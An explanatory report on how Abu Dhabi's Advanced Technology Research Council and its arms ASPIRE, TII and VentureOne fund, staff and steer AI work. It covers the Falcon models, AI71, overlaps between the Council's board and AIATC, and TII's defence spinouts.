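The largest sum attached to Falcon is a US$300 million pledge, which TII announced in February 2024 when it launched the Falcon Foundation. The foundation is a non-profit meant to support open-source AI, beginning with Falcon. TII's *UAE's Technology Innovation Institute Launches 'Falcon Foundation' to Champion Open-sourcing* (2024) names TII as a founding member and the source of the money. Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?* traces the funding to the Abu Dhabi government. The two accounts are compatible because the government owns TII.

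TII pledged the money in 2024, but it is unclear how much of it, if any, the foundation has spent. No accounts, grants or list of funded projects are publicly known.

VentureOne made a smaller and vaguer offer in May 2023. It would back viable ideas from people using Falcon 40B, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023). No company is known to have received money through the offer.

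VentureOne's clearest contribution was AI71, a company it launched with the Council in November 2023 to sell AI products built on Falcon. GFCC, an international network of competitiveness councils, describes AI71 as a way to make money from models that the government had paid for and TII gave away. Customers could pay AI71 for specialised products and for control over where their data went.

AI71's first announced customer was TAMM, Abu Dhabi's online platform for government services. In a pilot project, Falcon was to help TAMM answer residents' questions and analyse their feedback. The Department of Government Enablement, which runs TAMM, called TAMM the first organisation in the UAE to deploy Falcon. The outcome of the pilot is unknown. In November 2026 Hacid still described talking to government agencies in Emirati dialect as something the new models could make possible.

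The Council dealt with foreign governments itself. On 14 February 2024 it signed a memorandum with the Brazilian state of São Paulo (ATRC, 2024), and two days later it announced another with Uzbekistan (ATRC, 2024). Both governments agreed to "explore and drive the adoption" of Falcon and to encourage organisations to join the foundation. Both announcements name TII and AI71 as the "vital channels" for deploying Falcon. Neither mentions a purchase, a budget or a deadline, and no resulting government service is known.

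TII and AI71 have also worked together to reach private customers. They offer Falcon through the Bedrock Marketplace, where Amazon's cloud customers can choose AI models.

### Could ASPIRE have an unrecorded role?

Running contests is one of ASPIRE's main jobs, but TII ran its own Falcon contest, described in TII's *Falcon LLM Hackfest*, through a platform called MachineHack. Entrants tried to make Falcon 2 run four times faster or handle 64,000 tokens at once. They competed for prizes of US$10,000, and successful entrants could win job interviews with the Falcon team.

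AI71 held a separate ten-day hackathon with the platform lablab.ai. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Zawya's *AI71 awards top prize in global Falcon Hackathon*, and the winner built a tool for making chatbots with little coding. Zawya's *AI71 opens call for proposals* reported that AI71 later offered up to US$50,000 of computing power to developers with useful ideas for Falcon. This was much like grant-making, another of ASPIRE's usual roles.

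ASPIRE's absence from these announcements probably reflects how the work was divided. TII credits ASPIRE elsewhere, even for only "support" or "strategic vision". Timing doesn't explain the difference, because the announcement of the Maqta Gateway agreement names ASPIRE and came less than two months after the TAMM pilot announcement, which doesn't mention it.

More likely, TII did not need ASPIRE's usual process for Falcon, because that process starts with a client's problem. TII built a general-purpose model and released it to everyone, and AI71 then looked for customers. SteerAI, VentureOne's vehicle autonomy company, had ASPIRE's racing league as an early user, while AI71 started with a government platform.

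ASPIRE could still have helped in ways that left no public record. It may have privately introduced clients to AI71, or a project it arranged for TII may use a Falcon model. Researchers with ASPIRE grants could also have downloaded Falcon without telling anyone. The evidence that ASPIRE had no role is therefore strong for building and licensing the models, because technical papers and legal terms point to TII. It is much weaker for client introductions, because organisations rarely announce these.

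## How far do the Council's arms share staff, money and strategy on AI?

ASPIRE, TII and VentureOne report to the same Secretary-General and board, and the law gives the Council a single budget. There is much less evidence of sharing below that level. One man ran both ASPIRE and TII in 2022, but they now have separate chief executives. ASPIRE's largest known grants went to universities, and there is no known AI plan that binds all three arms.

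### Who runs what

Faisal Al Bannai has led the Council since its first day. Mohamed bin Zayed, then Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi, appointed him Secretary-General on 20 May 2020, in a resolution that the Government of Abu Dhabi published with the law. Under Article 7, the Secretary-General manages the Council day to day, proposes its strategy, structure, budget and prices to the board, and can hire consultants and set their pay. In 2023 the Executive Council also appointed a Director-General, according to a later issue of the Abu Dhabi government's gazette. The 2020 law does not mention that post, so it is unclear how the two officials divide the work.

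Al Bannai also chairs the defence group EDGE. Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council* (2025) listed him in both posts that October, and there is no sign that he has left either. He has also advised the UAE President on advanced technology since April 2024, with the rank of minister. He has no known executive post at TII, so his authority there seems to come from running the Council.

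These jobs can put him on both sides of a deal. For example, EDGE, which he chairs, agreed to pilot driverless transport in factories as a customer of TII and SteerAI, which both belong to the Council he runs. EDGE may well want the technology on its merits, but outsiders can learn little from such a deal about whether an independent buyer would want it.

ASPIRE and TII started with separate chief executives. ASPIRE's first was Arthur Morrish, a former senior executive at the American defence company Raytheon, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council appoints CEO to lead ASPIRE*. In August 2021 TII appointed Ray O. Johnson, a former chief technology officer of Lockheed Martin, as chief executive (Technology Innovation Institute, 2021).

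Johnson then took over ASPIRE while staying at TII. GFCC (2022) listed both his titles when he joined its board, as did the Abu Dhabi Space Debate, a conference, in a biography for its December 2022 meeting. He also used both titles in an ASPIRE press release published by Zawya, *Abu Dhabi's ASPIRE announces four Visiting International Professorships*, where he praised ASPIRE's programme and welcomed the professors on TII's behalf.

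ASPIRE's job at its launch included choosing research partners and allocating money, and for a time its head, Johnson, also ran a TII laboratory that could benefit from those choices. This linked ASPIRE and TII more closely than anything in the official process for passing work between the Council's arms. There is no evidence that Johnson favoured TII, and ASPIRE's known grants suggest he did not.

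The double appointment has since ended. Stephane Timpano was running ASPIRE in 2026, according to Inc. Arabia's *ASPIRE’s Stephane Timpano On How The MENA Can Help Shape Global Standards*. Najwa Aaraj, who had been chief researcher of TII's cryptography and robotics centres, succeeded Johnson as TII's chief executive and still held the post in June 2026. Reda Nidhakou runs VentureOne.

There are no documented transfers or secondments between the arms below this level. In the known senior appointments, each arm has mostly built its own team. Under Morrish, ASPIRE brought in two executive directors, Joe Godinho and Joe Musmanno, to lead its research programmes. In June 2024 the Technology Innovation Institute (2024) promoted Chaouki Kasmi, who had worked there for four years, to be its first chief innovation officer. Part of his job was to make sure prospective clients could use TII's research.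 That is close to what ASPIRE does, so TII apparently wanted its own person thinking about customers.

Communications staff may be an exception. ASPIRE's release about the professors lists a Council email address for journalists, while the racing league's press contact had a TII address. The arms therefore seem to share some publicity work, which may be one reason their announcements rarely distinguish one arm's work from another's.

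### One budget on paper

The 2020 law describes how the Council gets its money but not how it divides that money among its arms. The Secretary-General drafts an annual budget, the board approves it, and the Executive Council makes the final decision. The first financial year ran from May 2020 to the end of December 2021, and the Council has used calendar years since.

Under Article 10, the Council receives an annual sum from the government and may keep the returns on its investments. It may also accept donations and other revenue if the Executive Council approves. Public bodies, companies, individuals and research funders can also pay for specific research, and the Council spends their contributions outside its approved budget.

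Under that last provision, the approved budget could leave out a large project that a client had paid for, and so understate what the Council spends. If the oil company ADNOC is paying for TII's work on quantum sensors, for example, the budget might not include that money. The announcement of that project includes no figures.

The law includes checks on the Council's spending but keeps oversight within the government. The Council reports quarterly to the Executive Council. External auditors must check the accounts, but the Council's own board appoints them and sets their fees. The emirate's general financial rules also apply.

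With a single budget, the Council could legally either move funds freely between ASPIRE and TII or give each a fixed amount to manage separately, so the budget alone doesn't prove that the arms pool their money. It is unclear whether any of the arms publishes its own accounts, and most of the staff numbers they publicise cover the whole Council. One exception, the figure of 570 for TII in Johnson's 2022 biography, is now badly out of date.

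### Where ASPIRE's grants went

ASPIRE's grants are a more direct test of whether it funds TII. The three known programmes are worth AED 250 million (about US$68 million) in total.

The smallest, at AED 10 million, paid for the four visiting professorships. Khalifa University hosted Hany Farag, who works on sustainable transport, and Huai Wang, who specializes in power electronics. United Arab Emirates University hosted Adriano Camps, who studies remote sensing, and Zayed University hosted Jalel Ben Othman, who studies traffic management. Two of the projects involved AI. Wang's work included models that combine machine learning with physical laws, and Ben Othman planned to use AI to manage roads. TII hosted none of the professors, but Johnson hoped that its researchers would collaborate with them, which would bring TII ideas but not necessarily money.

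The AED 200 million programme funded three research institutes, for food security, precision medicine and sustainable energy, at Khalifa University and United Arab Emirates University. TII has centres for biotechnology and for renewable and sustainable energy, so it could have competed for at least some of this work or joined as a partner, but there is no known evidence that it did either.

The AED 40 million that the Council awarded to 53 projects, an average of about AED 755,000 each, is harder to trace. ASPIRE managed the money with Abu Dhabi's education department through two schemes, the Award for Research Excellence and the Young Investigator Award. The Abu Dhabi Media Office lists eight sectors, including health, manufacturing, and education and social sciences. The education department's involvement suggests that most recipients were at universities. Someone at TII may have won an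 award, but sums of this size would make little difference to an institute with hundreds of researchers.

ASPIRE is not known to fund TII. The Council presumably funds TII directly, and TII seems to control much more money than ASPIRE gives away. TII's US$300 million pledge to the Falcon Foundation was more than four times the combined value of all three ASPIRE programmes.

VentureOne's companies appear to receive money from within the Council along with TII's inventions. Nidhakou told Computer Weekly that "early internal funding" gives each start-up time to test its technology and hire people. He gave no amounts, and "internal" could mean VentureOne's own funds or money from elsewhere in the Council.

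### Two councils with many of the same members

The Council's board considers its arms' plans together. Middle East AI News' *ATRC plans to launch three new tech ventures by year end* (2024) describes a meeting that July at which the board reviewed TII's research, ASPIRE's programmes and VentureOne's next companies. The board also heard that people had downloaded Falcon models more than 45 million times. The planned companies would work on data security for the quantum era, driverless vehicles, and farming and planting robots. All three now exist, as QuantumGate, SteerAI and Nabat, so the board's plans produced results at least for VentureOne and TII.

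The research Council shares responsibility for AI policy with the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC), which Abu Dhabi created in January 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs AIATC, and its vice-chairman, Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, also chairs the research Council's board.

AIATC began with six members, three of whom were on that board. It added three more in February 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi reconstitutes AI policy council* (2025), and another two in October. Four of the five newcomers had attended the research Council's board meeting in July 2024. As a result, seven of the eight directors at that meeting now belong to AIATC:

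| Member | Other post | Joined AIATC |
|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed | Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi | January 2024 |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Head of the investment company Mubadala | January 2024 |
| Faisal Al Bannai | Secretary-General of the research Council, chair of EDGE | January 2024 |
| Ahmed Al Mazrouei | Chairman of the President's Office for Strategic Affairs | February 2025 |
| Sultan Al Jaber | Minister of Industry and Advanced Technology | February 2025 |
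| Mohamed Al Suwaidi | Minister of Investment | February 2025 |
| Ahmed Al Kuttab | Chairman of the Department of Government Enablement | October 2025 |

The eighth director was Mansoor Al Mansoori, who chaired the health department. AIATC's other four members are Sheikh Tahnoon; Jassem Al Zaabi, chair of Abu Dhabi's finance department; Humaid Abushibs, president of the UAE Accountability Authority; and Peng Xiao, chief executive of the technology company G42. The research Council's board may have changed since 2024, because its members serve three-year terms and the Crown Prince last reorganised it in 2023.

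AIATC and the research Council are formally at the same level. The 2020 law attaches the research Council to the Executive Council, which approves the research Council's strategy and budget. The Executive Council could attach the research Council to another body but is not known to have done so. No published text gives AIATC the power to approve TII's projects or ASPIRE's grants.

In practice AIATC looks senior to the research Council. The Ruler appoints AIATC's members himself, whereas the chairman of the Executive Council appoints the research Council's board. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council* (2024) argued that the new body brought technology strategy closer to the Ruler. AIATC also has a role in funding and research programmes, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues resolution*, so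 its work overlaps with the research Council's. The two bodies share so many members that they can probably settle most disagreements informally.

The overlap also includes customers. Al Kuttab's department runs TAMM, the government platform that became AI71's first announced customer. He joined the research Council's board in 2023, the same year AI71 and TAMM announced their pilot. Like EDGE's deals, this connection made it easier for the Council to find users for its products, but it also obscured how much demand there would be from outside customers.

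But AIATC has ties to models besides Falcon. In October 2025 Al Mubarak was also chair of the trustees of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which develops the K2 models. Abu Dhabi has kept funding more than one family of language models, and there is no sign that AIATC has tried to merge them or choose between them.

### Is there a shared plan for AI?

The closest thing to a shared AI plan is the emirate's digital strategy for 2025 to 2027, under which Abu Dhabi hopes to have the world's first "fully AI-native government" by the end of 2027. The strategy covers the government in general, and the announcements that link it to AIATC list no separate tasks for ASPIRE, TII or VentureOne.

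The arms can adopt a common research priority. In February 2026 ASPIRE signed an agreement with one of its clients, the Abu Dhabi Projects and Infrastructure Centre, to develop and test new construction technology. The agreement made buildings and infrastructure a research focus for the whole Council, according to Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi Projects and Infrastructure Centre, ASPIRE partner to accelerate infrastructure innovation* (2026). At least in principle, it therefore set a direction for TII and VentureOne as well. Nothing similar is known for AI, but the law requires the Council to submit strategic plans to the Executive Council, so an unpublished AI plan could exist.

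Defence is where TII's recent AI work has the clearest common direction. In June 2026 three companies built on its technology made their international debut at Eurosatory, a defence exhibition in Paris. Technology Innovation Institute's *From Deep Science to Defence Deployment* (2026) describes their products:

- TACTICA AI combines satellite images, radar, maps, sensor readings and public information, then suggests what a commander should do next.
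- SIRBAI plans missions for large groups of autonomous machines and coordinates them, so that an operator can supervise the mission without steering each machine.
- CENTAURE.AI connects to an organisation's existing cameras and sensors, looks for threats and manages the response.

TII developed the technology behind its spinout TACTICA AI in less than 35 days, according to Middle East AI News' *TII spinout TACTICA AI brings Agentic AI to mission-critical ops* (2026), and TACTICA AI reported that customers were already using it in the field. To work that fast, TII presumably relied on software it already had. The short schedule also left little time for ASPIRE's usual process with clients.

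TII's announcement presents all three companies as part of a pipeline that supports EDGE, but it does not mention ASPIRE or VentureOne. MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi’s TACTICA AI Launches Agentic AI Platform for Mission-Critical Operations* does link TACTICA AI to VentureOne. Al Bannai runs the Council and chairs EDGE, so he may have done more than any formal process to connect this research with a customer.

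The announcement also promises that "the human decides" in all three products. This is hard to reconcile with its description of CENTAURE.AI, which can carry out a response as well as recommend one. TII has not explained whether a person must approve every action first or only watches and steps in when something goes wrong, a considerable difference for a security system.
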